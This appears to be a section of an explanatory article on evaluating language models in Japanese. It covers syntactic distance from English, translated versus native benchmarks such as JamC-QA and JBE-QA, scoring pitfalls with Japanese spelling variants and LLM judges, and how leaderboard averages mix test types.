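For vectors of ones and zeros, *x* · *y* is the number of features that both languages have, and |*x*| is the square root of the number of features that the first language has. Every language in this example has three features. English shares two of them with French, so their distance is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. It shares one with Japanese, which gives 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Korean would have the same column as Japanese, so the distance between them would be zero.

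URIEL+ applies the same calculation to many more features and separates syntax, which includes word order, from word formation, sound patterns and inventories of sounds. By default it uses the angle between the vectors instead of the cosine, which puts the syntactic distance between English and French at 0.45. Both measures give every feature the same weight, regardless of how much harder it makes a sentence to process.

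Missing data is a bigger problem. Khan and colleagues found that 87% of the values in the combined database were missing, since linguists have described few of the world's languages in full. URIEL+ can estimate missing values, for instance by copying them from the most similar languages, which was right about 87% of the time in their tests. Major languages such as English and Japanese have far fewer gaps, but errors can affect well-described languages too. The original URIEL put the syntactic distance between Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly identical, at 0.71, and between English and French at only 0.46. URIEL+ puts the distance between Croatian and Serbian at zero.

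### A test of distance and resource level in 37 languages

Guo and Sasano (2026), in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, used URIEL+ to study 37 languages. Each language makes up more than 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. This cutoff excludes Swahili and Yoruba. They measure a language's resource level as the base-10 logarithm of its page count over twelve monthly collections, so one extra unit means ten times as many pages. The value is 8.37 for Korean and 9.20 for Japanese, which ranks behind only English, Russian and German.

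Guo and Sasano tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model): Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen3. They used Belebele, the reading test, and MMLU-ProX, a harder variant of MMLU with ten options per question. They also tested round-trip translation by having each model translate English sentences into another language and back. For each language, they used 500 sentences from news articles and measured how similar the resulting sentences were to the originals with BERTScore, an automatic measure that matches words by their meaning in context.

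Each model's scores across languages were then correlated with cosine distance from English and with resource level. A Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that scores fall in a straight line as distance grows, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the six models.

| Test | Languages | Syntactic distance | Resource level | Both combined |
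|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 37 | −0.41 to −0.60 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| MMLU-ProX | 19 | −0.59 to −0.78 | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Round-trip translation | 37 | −0.60 to −0.72 | 0.20 to 0.51 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

All six models did worse in languages further from English and better in languages with more text. Scores correlated more strongly with syntactic distance than with differences in sounds or word formation. Based on the squared correlations, 17% to 61% of the variation in scores between languages is associated with syntactic distance. The individual figures are imprecise. With 37 languages, a correlation of −0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.34 to −0.77, and the intervals for MMLU-ProX are wider because it covers only 19 of the languages.

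### Combining distance and resource level

The last column of the table comes from an index that adds the two measures together:

*f* = *α* · 10 · (1 − Syn) + (1 − *α*) · Res

Syn is the syntactic distance from English, and Res is the resource level. The weight *α* ranges from 0 (resource level only) to 1 (distance only). The factor of 10 puts the two measures on a similar scale.

Japanese and Swedish illustrate how it works. The resource levels below are Guo and Sasano's, while the distances are invented for the example.

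| | Res | Syn | *f* at *α* = 0.1 | *f* at *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 9.20 | 0.65 | 8.63 | 6.35 |
| Swedish | 8.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 | 8.16 |

At *α* = 0.5, the Japanese value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 9.20, or 6.35. Japanese has almost eight times as many web pages as Swedish, which puts it ahead at a low *α*, but above about 0.17 the index predicts a higher score in Swedish. In the real data, Korean scored lower on round-trip translation than its amount of text would suggest, and the combined index removed that anomaly for Qwen3 8B.

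Guo and Sasano tried 101 values of *α* for each model and test and reported the one with the highest correlation. These values include 0 and 1, which each use one measure alone, so the best combined Pearson correlation can't be weaker than that of the better single measure, and only the size of the improvement is informative. For Qwen3 8B on round-trip translation, the correlation rose from 0.61 with distance alone, ignoring the sign, to 0.73. Adding a random, irrelevant second measure would raise it to only about 0.62 on average, so the fitting explains little of that gain. For Gemma 3, adding the second measure left the correlation at 0.72. Choosing *α* on some languages and predicting scores in the others would be a stricter test, but Guo and Sasano wanted to find out whether the two measures complement each other, not to forecast scores.

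The published correlations also allow a check on whether distance is merely a stand-in for lack of text. Let *s* be the correlation of scores with closeness to English (1 − Syn), *r* their correlation with resource level, *R* the best combined correlation, and *c* the correlation between closeness and resource level. Then

*R*² = (*s*² + *r*² − 2*src*) / (1 − *c*²)

For Qwen3 8B on round-trip translation, *s* = 0.61, *r* = 0.47 and *R* = 0.73, so *c* is about 0.12. Nearly all the other results on the 37 languages imply a *c* between 0.12 and 0.16. Among these languages, then, those close to English have only slightly more text than distant ones, so a shortage of text cannot explain the relationship with distance. For the 19 languages of MMLU-ProX, *c* is about 0.44, which makes the effects of distance and amount of text harder to separate. Controlling for resource level weakens Qwen3 8B's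 correlation with distance on MMLU-ProX from −0.63 to about −0.51.

Page counts are only a rough guide to what a model learned from, because developers filter web text, add other sources and give some languages extra weight. They often don't publish the proportions.

### Does distance cause the lower scores?

Guo and Sasano conclude that distance from English and resource level strongly affect performance. Their data is consistent with that, but Belebele and MMLU-ProX are both translated tests, and translation quality may also depend on distance.

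*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) compares language models' translation scores on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, with six kinds of distance between languages, taken from the original URIEL database. For many of the models, scores fell moderately as syntactic distance grew. Translations between Chinese and French, for example, scored lower on average than those between French and Italian.

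Suppose a model is equally good at every language and answers 85% of sound questions correctly. Suppose also that translation errors make no questions unanswerable in the languages closest to English, but that the share of unanswerable questions rises steadily with distance, reaching 8% in the most distant languages. If the model can only guess among four options on those questions, its score in the most distant languages would be 0.08 × (0.85 − 0.25), or 4.8 points, lower than in the closest ones. Scores would fall in a nearly straight line with distance from English, even though the model is equally good at every language.

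Human translators or checkers worked on Belebele and MMLU-ProX, so translation errors probably affect their scores much less than they would with raw machine translation. Errors may still have some effect, since the Icelandic Belebele confuses Turkey with the bird. To test this directly, researchers could have bilingual readers rate a sample of items in every language and include those ratings in the analysis. If the correlation with distance disappeared, translation quality would be the better explanation.

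Other factors also vary with distance from English. Twenty-five of the 37 languages are European. Most of these share an alphabet with English, many share much of its vocabulary, and their speakers live in countries that the question writers were more likely to write about. Japanese differs from English in all these respects as well as in grammar. Related languages such as Czech and Slovak are also alike in almost every respect, so the study has fewer than 37 independent cases.

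On round-trip translation, scores also fell with phonological distance from English, the difference in sound patterns, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.39. The models were reading and writing text, so sound patterns themselves are unlikely to have made much difference. A more likely reason is that languages with similar sounds tend to be similar in other ways. If so, this may also explain some of the stronger correlation with syntax.

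*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tests the cause more directly by examining the internal activity of XGLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in 17 languages. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to tell whether a sentence's verb agrees with its subject. They trained it in one language and tested it in another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Accuracy fell as the syntactic distance between the two languages increased, with a correlation of −0.66, as one would expect if the model handles similar languages in a shared way.

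The pattern changed when the researchers used steering, which meant altering the model's internal activity based on what they had learned from one language and measuring the effect in another. Steering worked across languages, and its benefit did not shrink in proportion to distance. The falling probe accuracy also had a simpler possible cause. Languages that were further from the rest on average had less reliable probes to begin with (a correlation of −0.74). In four languages, the probe was no better than chance even when tested in its own language, so it could not be expected to work in others.

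This experiment tested one small model on one point of grammar, and it measured distance between all pairs of languages, not only from English, so it doesn't rule out an effect of distance on benchmark scores. It does show that a strong correlation with distance can fail to predict what happens when someone changes the supposed cause. English may not always score highest, either. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) cites studies in which other languages did better, possibly because of how software divides text into tokens.

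### What round-trip translation avoids

Round-trip translation needs no translated questions, so the only translation errors are the model's own, which the test is meant to detect. The correlation with syntactic distance was just as strong on this task (−0.60 to −0.72), so faulty test items cannot fully explain Guo and Sasano's results.

However, the method is itself biased against distant languages. In an invented example, "The tenant left his keys in the flat" translates naturally into Japanese as 借主は部屋に鍵を忘れた (*karinushi wa heya ni kagi o wasureta*), word for word "tenant (topic) room-in key (object) forgot". The Japanese sentence doesn't need "his", and *kagi* can mean one key or several, so it may be translated back into English as "The tenant left the key in the room." Both translations are good, but the result no longer matches the original. French keeps the possessive and the plural,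 so the same sentence would come back from French almost unchanged.

Some of the loss therefore comes from differences in what the two grammars express, not from any fault in the model. Less natural Japanese can even make the original easier to recover, as when a translation keeps *kare no* ("his").

A single round-trip score also mixes two skills, writing Japanese and reading it. *M-GATE* (2026), a 29-language benchmark that uses 100 English sentences chosen because their meaning often gets lost in translation, acknowledges that it mixes errors made translating out of English with errors made translating back. Someone who wants a model to write letters in Japanese cares mostly about the first step.

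Even so, round-trip scores can be useful for comparing models. Skorobogat and colleagues tested three large open models, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that does not. They compared the scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Across seven languages including Japanese, the round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the users' ratings, while scores on a translated set of competition mathematics problems had a correlation of −0.09. A correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings of the six versions differ only by one swap of neighbours, and agreement this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But two versions of the same model are not independent cases, and users may reward qualities other than good Japanese.

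### Why larger models may differ

Guo and Sasano found that model size had little effect on the correlation between Belebele scores and syntactic distance from English. The correlation was −0.45 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, −0.49 for the 14-billion version and −0.46 for the 32-billion version. These similar correlations alone do not show that the disadvantage of distant languages stays the same as models grow.

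The correlation between a language's distance from English and a model's score doesn't measure how much the score drops. Suppose three languages have distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from English. One model scores 90%, 80% and 70% in them, and another scores 90%, 89.9% and 89.8%. Both have a correlation of exactly −1, but the first model loses 20 points from the nearest language to the furthest, and the second loses 0.2. A developer could therefore remove nearly all of a model's weakness in distant languages without changing the correlation. The size of the drop also varies between real models. Of Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, one scores 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, and the other scores 13% lower.

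The kinds of mistakes may change with size too. Skorobogat and colleagues read the errors of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters in 11 languages. On the translated mathematics problems, the model had usually understood the question and then made a mistake in logic or calculation. In French, Russian and Thai, every error was of this kind. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese came from missing or wrong factual knowledge. The models they studied also did most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. If a model rarely misreads questions, the grammar of the language can do little to lower its score on a multiple-choice test.

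Writing may still be harder than reading for these models. Skorobogat and colleagues also built a test called Lost in Translation, in which a model translates a text through a sequence of languages and back into English. A language model then grades the result, and a score of 80 or more counts as faithful and usable. The best open models scored above 88 on sequences of languages with plenty of text, but below 50 on sequences of low-resource languages. A translated multiple-choice test would miss most of that difference, because the model only has to pick a letter.

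The Japanese results on small models are therefore most relevant to people who run them, for instance on their own computers. They do not establish that the largest models have a grammatical handicap in Japanese, and those models score too close to the ceiling on Global MMLU for a small handicap to be visible.

### Scoring answers in Japanese

Scoring can also create a gap between languages, because each common scoring method can fail in its own way in Japanese.

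Scoring of multiple-choice questions usually goes wrong when a program tries to find the chosen letter in the reply. Empty and unreadable replies distorted some of Lin and colleagues' Chinese results, and Japanese replies can cause other errors. A model may output the full-width letter Ａ, which a computer treats as a different character from A. It may also write *A de wa naku B* ("not A but B"), and a program that takes the first letter it finds will record A. A program that searches for "the answer is" has to search instead for *kotae wa* and other Japanese phrases that introduce an answer.

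To be marked correct, a short written answer often has to match one on a list exactly. It is easy to remove a polite *desu* with software, as Hupkes and Bogoychev did, but spelling differences are harder to handle because many Japanese words have several correct written forms.

| Answer on the list | Also correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20歳 (20 years old) | ２０歳 | Full-width digits |
| 20歳 | 二十歳 | Numerals in kanji |
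| りんご (apple) | リンゴ, 林檎 | Hiragana, katakana or kanji |
| 引っ越し (moving house) | 引越し | How much of the word is in hiragana |
| コンピューター (computer) | コンピュータ | Final long-vowel mark |

If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly but writes one in ten of those answers in a form that is not on the list of accepted answers, it scores 63%. English has variants too, such as "20" and "twenty", but fewer of them. Standard software for tidying text can convert full-width digits to ordinary ones, but it does not match りんご with 林檎, two spellings of the word for "apple". Converting every answer to its pronunciation would match those two, but would also treat 橋 (*hashi*, "bridge") and 箸 (*hashi*, "chopsticks") as the same answer. The safest method is to list every acceptable form, but a Japanese speaker has to do this for each question.

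Longer answers have to be read to be scored, and researchers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Fu and Liu (2025), cited in *M-GATE*, found that such judges make inconsistent decisions across languages, most of all in low-resource ones. Partly for this reason, *M-GATE* uses round-trip translation, so that the judge has to compare only two English texts. It also checks the judge's decisions against those of three people.

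Some figures for Japanese come from *Assessing the Japanese Language Understanding Capabilities of LLMs*, a presentation by Miyao from the research centre behind the LLM-jp models. One of the centre's tests, jculture, asks about everyday Japanese culture, such as the size of a *shinsho*, a standard small paperback format. People and a model each rated the answers for correctness and usefulness.

| Model | Human rating | Model judge's rating |
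|---|---|---|
| llm-jp-3 8x13B | 2.69 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.65 | 2.29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.28 | 2.27 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the human raters put GPT-4 almost level with the Japanese model, and the judge put it almost level with Qwen. Miyao calls these results informal, and all three models are old. Even so, the results suggest that a judge can be nearly right about two models and well off about a third. The centre reports that its general judging tool correlates highly with human ratings but tends to score slightly too high on some measures. The centre's main test suite, llm-jp-eval, avoids model judges to stay objective, so it has the limits of fixed scoring rules.

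Judges that are less accurate in Japanese can create a gap or hide one. If *a* is the true share of correct answers, *f* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the observed score is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*m*

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in both languages, and the judge rejects 2% of the correct answers in each. The judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers in English but 30% in Japanese. The model scores 79.4% in English and 84.4% in Japanese, so it seems to be five points better in Japanese. A judge that is too strict about unfamiliar but correct Japanese would make the model seem worse in Japanese.

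Researchers can estimate both error rates by having Japanese speakers mark a sample of the answers that the judge has already marked. The corrected score is (observed − *m*) / (1 − *f* − *m*), which here is (0.844 − 0.30) / 0.68, or 80%. The sample needs enough wrong answers, because *m* depends only on those. If a model is right 80% of the time, a sample of 200 answers would include only about 40 wrong ones. The error rates can also differ between models, as the ratings of GPT-4 suggest, so each model in a comparison needs its own sample.

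## What tests written in Japanese have shown

A test written in Japanese from the start has no translation errors and no traces of English wording, but its questions may have little to do with Japan. Oka, Shibata and Yoshida (2025) point out that one such test, JCommonsenseQA, which tests everyday common sense with five options per question, has many questions about things that people know in any country. They found that models trained mainly on English scored about as well on it as models trained on Japanese. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did nearly as well as the version with 405 billion.

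The JMMLU questions written for Japanese school subjects didn't separate the best models either, because they were too easy. Oka and colleagues therefore set out to write a harder test about Japan, called JamC-QA.

### How JamC-QA works

Eleven annotators wrote the first questions, each writing seven to ten a day. They could use Wikipedia and similar sites to check facts but not to find them, because otherwise a model's score might depend on whether its developers had trained it on those sites. For each question they wrote one correct option and three wrong ones.

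One question asks for the date 7 January 1989 in the Japanese calendar, which counts years by the emperor's reign. The answer is 7 January of Shōwa 64, the last day of that era. A tempting wrong option is 7 January of Heisei 1, but the Heisei era began the next day. Other questions ask for the word for putting away the pine decorations after New Year (*matsu-osame*), or which official certificate a convenience store can't issue.

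The team then tested all 1,596 questions on eight small models and dropped the easy ones, defined as those that at least four models answered correctly, which left 1,045. One dropped question asks which prefecture hosts the Sendai Tanabata festival. Anyone who knows where Sendai is can answer it without knowing about the festival.

This filter slightly favours models trained on Japanese. Of the eight small models, five were general and three had either received extra training on Japanese or learned mostly from it. The filter dropped questions that only the five general models could answer but kept those that only the three Japanese models could answer. However, Oka and colleagues found that eight large models ranked in the same order before and after filtering, so the filter did not create the Japanese models' lead.

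*JamC-QA* (Oka, Shibata and Yoshida, 2026), a paper presented at the LREC conference, describes the finished test, which has 2,309 questions in eight categories. A model has to write out the text of its chosen option instead of the letter, and the answer counts only if it matches the correct option exactly. A model that wrote "Shōwa 64" without the month and day would get no credit.

### Results by category

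The *Dataset Card for JamC-QA* gives results for ten models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Category | Questions | Sarashina2 8x70B | Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B | LLM-jp 3.1 8x13B | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 640 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| Customs | 200 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Regional identity | 397 | 76.1 | 58.9 | 58.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 |
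| Geography | 272 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
| History | 343 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 67.9 | 60.6 |
| Government | 110 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Law | 299 | 63.2 | 78.3 | 50.2 | 62.9 | 56.2 |
| Healthcare | 48 | 91.7 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| All | 2,309 | 72.5 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are general multilingual models, and the other three are Japanese. Developers trained Sarashina2 and LLM-jp 3.1 on Japanese text from the beginning, which is called training from scratch. A group in Tokyo made Swallow by training Meta's Llama 3.3 further on a large amount of Japanese text, a method called continual pretraining.

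Six Japanese models scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama is almost six times the size of Swallow. LLM-jp 3.1 did not, so Japanese training does not guarantee a high score. SB Intuitions, which employs Oka and colleagues, makes Sarashina, the top-scoring model. The annotators may have shared some of the ideas of Sarashina's developers about what matters in Japan, but Swallow comes from a different group and scored almost as high.

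Sarashina2 leads Swallow by 17 points on regional identity, which includes dialects and local place names, but trails it by 15 on law. Oka and colleagues found the same pattern among Japanese models more generally. Models trained from scratch were stronger on local and cultural questions, while those trained further from a general model were stronger on administration and law. In 2025 they suggested that some of the law and healthcare questions still tested facts that are the same everywhere, such as the number of permanent teeth, which a model could have learned in English. This can't fully explain the law results, because Llama 3.1 405B has far more general knowledge than Swallow but scored 15 points lower.

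Category scores matter when choosing a model. For a service that answers questions about city offices and the law, the relevant figures are those for the 409 questions on these two subjects, of which Swallow got 78% right and Sarashina2 66%. Sarashina2 has the higher overall score because culture and regional identity make up 45% of the test. Differences in healthcare scores mean little, because that category has only 48 questions and Sarashina2 got three more right than Swallow.

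### Newer models

These ten models are now old, so newer results are useful. In *FrameBench*, Yano and Sasano (2026) compared newer models' JamC-QA scores, taken mostly from a public leaderboard, with scores on the Japanese version of MMLU-ProX, the translated exam with ten options per question. They also ran the models on their own test, FrameBench, which measures whether a model can distinguish two situations described with the same verb. In an English example, "He left the bank after talking with a friend" describes walking out of a building, while "He left the bank at the age of sixty" describes giving up a job.

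| Model | MMLU-ProX in Japanese | JamC-QA | FrameBench in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 96.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 68.6 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 83.5 | 59.1 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.4 | 48.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 76.1 | 51.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.9 | 47.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.1 | 40.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 70.8 | 46.9 | 84.0 |
| LLM-jp 4 8B | 62.3 | 51.4 | 84.5 |

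GPT-5 and Gemma 4 31B are less than one point apart on the translated exam but 17 points apart on JamC-QA. Qwen3 32B has four times as many parameters as LLM-jp 4 8B and leads it by almost 14 points on the exam, but trails it by four on questions about Japan.

GPT-5, a general model from August 2025, scored 13 points higher on JamC-QA than Sarashina2, the best Japanese model on the dataset card. The two results come from different test setups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the best general models probably lead by more now.

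Extra Japanese training still helps smaller models. Both Qwen3 Swallow models do better on questions about Japan than the Qwen3 models of the same size. A newer general model can outscore them, though. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored seven points higher on JamC-QA than Qwen3 Swallow 32B, which was released four days later but builds on the previous generation of Qwen.

The FrameBench results suggest that this training mainly adds knowledge. Qwen3 Swallow scored a point or less below Qwen3 at both sizes. FrameBench was also made for Japanese. GPT-5 drafted its items from a Japanese database of verbs and the situations they describe, one of the authors rewrote unnatural phrasing, and native speakers checked the results. Several models scored above the human reference of 94.9%. That reference may overstate human accuracy, because Yano and Sasano kept only items that at least two of three annotators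 had answered correctly. The best models therefore have little trouble with this kind of Japanese, but some of them still miss three or four in ten questions about Japan.

Longer reasoning doesn't close that gap. When Qwen3.5 27B reasons before answering, its score rises by nine points on the translated exam but by only three on JamC-QA. Some of this difference may come from the setup, because Yano and Sasano ran the no-reasoning tests themselves but took the scores with reasoning from the leaderboard. Still, one would expect reasoning to help less on JamC-QA, since a model can work out an algebra problem but can't deduce the name for putting away the New Year pine decorations.

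Even the stronger models can differ widely in their knowledge of Japan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 93 on Artificial Analysis's index of reasoning in Japanese, but Gemini did far better on MSQA's questions about Japan.

### The Japanese bar exam

JMMLU has no questions on professional law. Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) built a legal test, *JBE-QA*, from the multiple-choice questions in Japanese bar exams from 2015 to 2024.

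A typical exam question presents several statements about a point of law, and the candidate chooses the option that correctly labels each one true or false. Cao and colleagues split the questions into separate statements, which gave them 3,464 items: 1,998 on the Civil Code, 811 on the Penal Code and 655 on the Constitution. This makes the test easier than the exam, so the scores can't be compared with candidates' marks. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, would get every statement in a three-statement question right only 61% of the time (0.85³).

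Models had to reply with 1 for true or 0 for false. The researchers scored them with *F1* = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), the same formula as MSQA's score, where *p* is the share of a model's "true" answers that are right and *r* is the share of true statements that it marks as true.

A model that answers at random gets an F1 of about 0.49. A model that always answers "true" gets 0.645, because 47.6% of the statements are true, which gives it a precision of 0.476 and a recall of 1. An F1 in the low 0.60s is therefore not evidence of legal knowledge.

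The study covers 26 models, counting three Claude models twice, once with reasoning and once without. The table gives results for some of them, both with no solved examples in the instructions and with four.

| Model | Type | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | General | 0.814 | 0.861 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | General | 0.077 | 0.828 |
| GPT-5 | General | 0.794 | 0.783 |
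| Qwen2.5 72B | General | 0.707 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B | Japanese | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 0.678 | 0.620 |
| ABEJA V2 32B | Japanese | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | General | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| LLM-jp 3.1 13B | Japanese | 0.582 | 0.244 |

Large general models with reasoning did best, well ahead of every Japanese model. Swallow did better than Llama 3.3, the general model it started from, and ABEJA did better than Qwen2.5 32B, which it started from. But Qwen2.5 72B, a larger general model, did about as well as Swallow and ABEJA. The two LLM-jp models, which were trained from scratch, did worst of the Japanese models.

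Two of the very low scores come from the scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually added an explanation after its 1 or 0, and the software counted any such reply as "false". With reasoning on and no examples, only 4% of its replies had the required form. Four examples raised that to 99.9%, and its score became the second highest in the study. The examples had the opposite effect on LLM-jp 3.1 13B, which answered and then wrote about cash and extortion, the subject of the last example. Its low score in the last column is therefore weak evidence of how much law it knows.

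Every model got one statement about arson wrong. The statement was that a man who lives alone in a house he owns, burns it down for the insurance money and endangers the public is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. This is correct in Japanese law, where a building counts as uninhabited if nobody but the arsonist lives there, and an insured house counts as someone else's property. A model that reads the Japanese words in their everyday sense will judge the statement false.

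The exam papers are on the Ministry of Justice's website, so some models may have seen the questions and answers during training. JamC-QA's annotators wrote new questions, which gives it an advantage over tests built from old exams, but that advantage fades once a test is public. Exams, however, give researchers thousands of expertly written questions at little cost. For *ShigyoBench*, Todo and Ishikawa collected 8,979 questions from eight Japanese professional exams, including those for patent attorneys, estate agents and accountants.

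### Clinical work

A licensing exam is weak evidence of whether a model can do a profession's paperwork. *J-ClinicalBench* (Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) has nine tasks that test how well models understand, reason about and write clinical text in Japanese. Collections of Japanese clinical documents are scarce, so experts wrote 227 new documents, which the team used to build five datasets. The researchers used the full benchmark to compare leading commercial models with open Japanese ones.

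Such a test is closer to hospital work than JamC-QA's 48 healthcare questions, which cover facts such as which vaccinations Japanese municipalities provide. It also costs more to make because experts have to write the documents.

### What Japanese training text adds

*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2024) compares 35 models on 19 benchmarks in Japanese and English to find out which abilities a model can learn from English text and which need Japanese text. Scores on some English tests correlated strongly with scores on their Japanese translations, at 0.91 for MMLU and JMMLU, 0.94 for a pair of arithmetic tests and 0.98 for a pair of programming tests. Scores on NIILC, a set of questions based on Japanese Wikipedia, correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests.

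Saito and colleagues looked for patterns across all 19 scores using principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few combined ones. They first rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for 65.2% of the variation in scores and the second for 15.4%.

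The weights, called loadings, show what a component measures. The table lists some loadings from a second analysis, which covered only the 20 models trained from scratch.

| Benchmark | Origin | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| JMMLU | Mostly translated | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic (MGSM) | Translated | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| JCommonsenseQA | Japanese | 0.25 | 0.05 |
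| JEMHopQA | Japanese | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| NIILC | Japanese | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Translation into Japanese | News articles | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Nearly every benchmark has a similar loading on the first component, so the component works as a measure of general ability. The exceptions are translation from English into Japanese and the two sets of questions about Japan. These three have the largest loadings on the second component. If one model is two units above another on the second component and equal on the rest, then under this analysis it should score 1.08 standard deviations higher on NIILC (2 × 0.54) but only 0.28 higher on JMMLU.

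Although JCommonsenseQA was written in Japanese, its scores in the table follow general ability almost as closely as MMLU scores do. This fits Oka and colleagues' finding that the test couldn't separate Japanese models from general ones.

Saito and colleagues then compared the components with each model's training compute in each language, estimated as the number of parameters times the number of training tokens in that language. General ability correlated at 0.92 with training compute in English. The second component correlated at 0.78 with training compute in Japanese and only 0.16 with that in English. They concluded that training on Japanese text isn't needed for academic subjects, arithmetic or programming, but does improve knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese.

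The first half of that conclusion rests partly on translated tests. JMMLU and MMLU have mostly the same questions, so a model that learned the answers in English can be expected to do well on both. The team considered whether the overlap had inflated the correlations and showed that chance variation from the choice of questions was small compared with the differences between models, but this check doesn't address the effect of the shared subjects. A 0.91 correlation is good evidence that JMMLU measures much the same thing as MMLU, but it can't show how models would do on academic questions chosen by Japanese teachers.

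The study used existing models, which also differed in many ways besides the amount of Japanese text in their training. Comparing versions of the same model reduces this problem. In Oka and colleagues' 2025 tests, Llama 3.1 70B scored 42.8% on the early version of JamC-QA, and a Swallow model made by training it further on Japanese scored 61.1%.

Later work by Saito's group, which runs the Swallow Project, supports the original result. The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes three models that the group trained further on 200 billion tokens, nearly half of them from Japanese web pages. They scored 3.6 to 4.6 points higher on JamC-QA than the corresponding Qwen3 models. In Yano and Sasano's figures, which come from a later version of the leaderboard with different settings, the smallest model gained 6.8 points and the largest gained 4.6. On the translated MMLU-ProX, the smallest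 Swallow model did no better than Qwen3.

The group also tested the smallest model after each stage of training. Its scores on JamC-QA and translation hardly changed after continual pretraining, although later stages improved its science and mathematics scores. Knowledge of Japan therefore seems to come from pretraining on large amounts of text, and training a model to follow instructions or reason seems to add little. The pretraining data also included English, mathematics, code and questions generated from Japanese Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Japanese web text.

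GPT-5 scores high on JamC-QA, although OpenAI didn't build it specially for Japanese. This can be consistent with the 2024 study, which measures effort by multiplying Japanese training tokens by model size. A very large general model can rank high on that measure even if Japanese is a small share of its training data.

### How leaderboards mix the two kinds of test

Public leaderboards usually rank models in Japanese by an average score, and most combine tests about Japan with tests that came from English. For example, the suite llm-jp-eval has six question-answering tests, according to the National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2025). JamC-QA, NIILC, JEMHopQA and the quiz JAQKET are Japanese, while TriviaQA and DROP were first written in English. The suite also supplies the scores for the Open Japanese LLM Leaderboard, which has more than 20 datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Introduction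 to the Open Leaderboard for Japanese LLMs* (2024).

The Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2* shows how the mix of tests can affect models' averages. In August 2025, its Japanese average covered five tests. Only JEMHopQA was about knowledge of Japan, and the other four were Japanese versions of English tests of university subjects, science, mathematics and programming. The project's own Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B beat OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on JEMHopQA, by 0.658 to 0.635, but gpt-oss-120b had the higher average and ranked sixth overall. The project acknowledged that the shortage of knowledge tests had lowered its models' averages, as had their lack of long reasoning.

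It also found that the leading models scored almost the same on the Japanese and English versions of tests in mathematics, science and university subjects. Most of their Japanese average therefore repeats what an English leaderboard already shows.

The Swallow Project has since changed its mix of tests. It replaced JEMHopQA with JamC-QA in October 2025, later added translation in both directions, and in May 2026 began counting a test of following instructions, some of them specific to Japanese, such as replying only in hiragana. It also dropped a mathematics test on which the best models scored near the maximum. There are now eight Japanese tests. If they count equally, a ten-point gain on JamC-QA raises a model's average by 1.25 points.

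The weight given to each test in an average can decide which model ranks first. LLM-jp 4 8B scores 4.2 points higher than Qwen3 32B on JamC-QA but 13.6 points lower on MMLU-ProX. In an average of those two tests, JamC-QA would need 76% of the weight (13.6/17.8) for the two models to tie.

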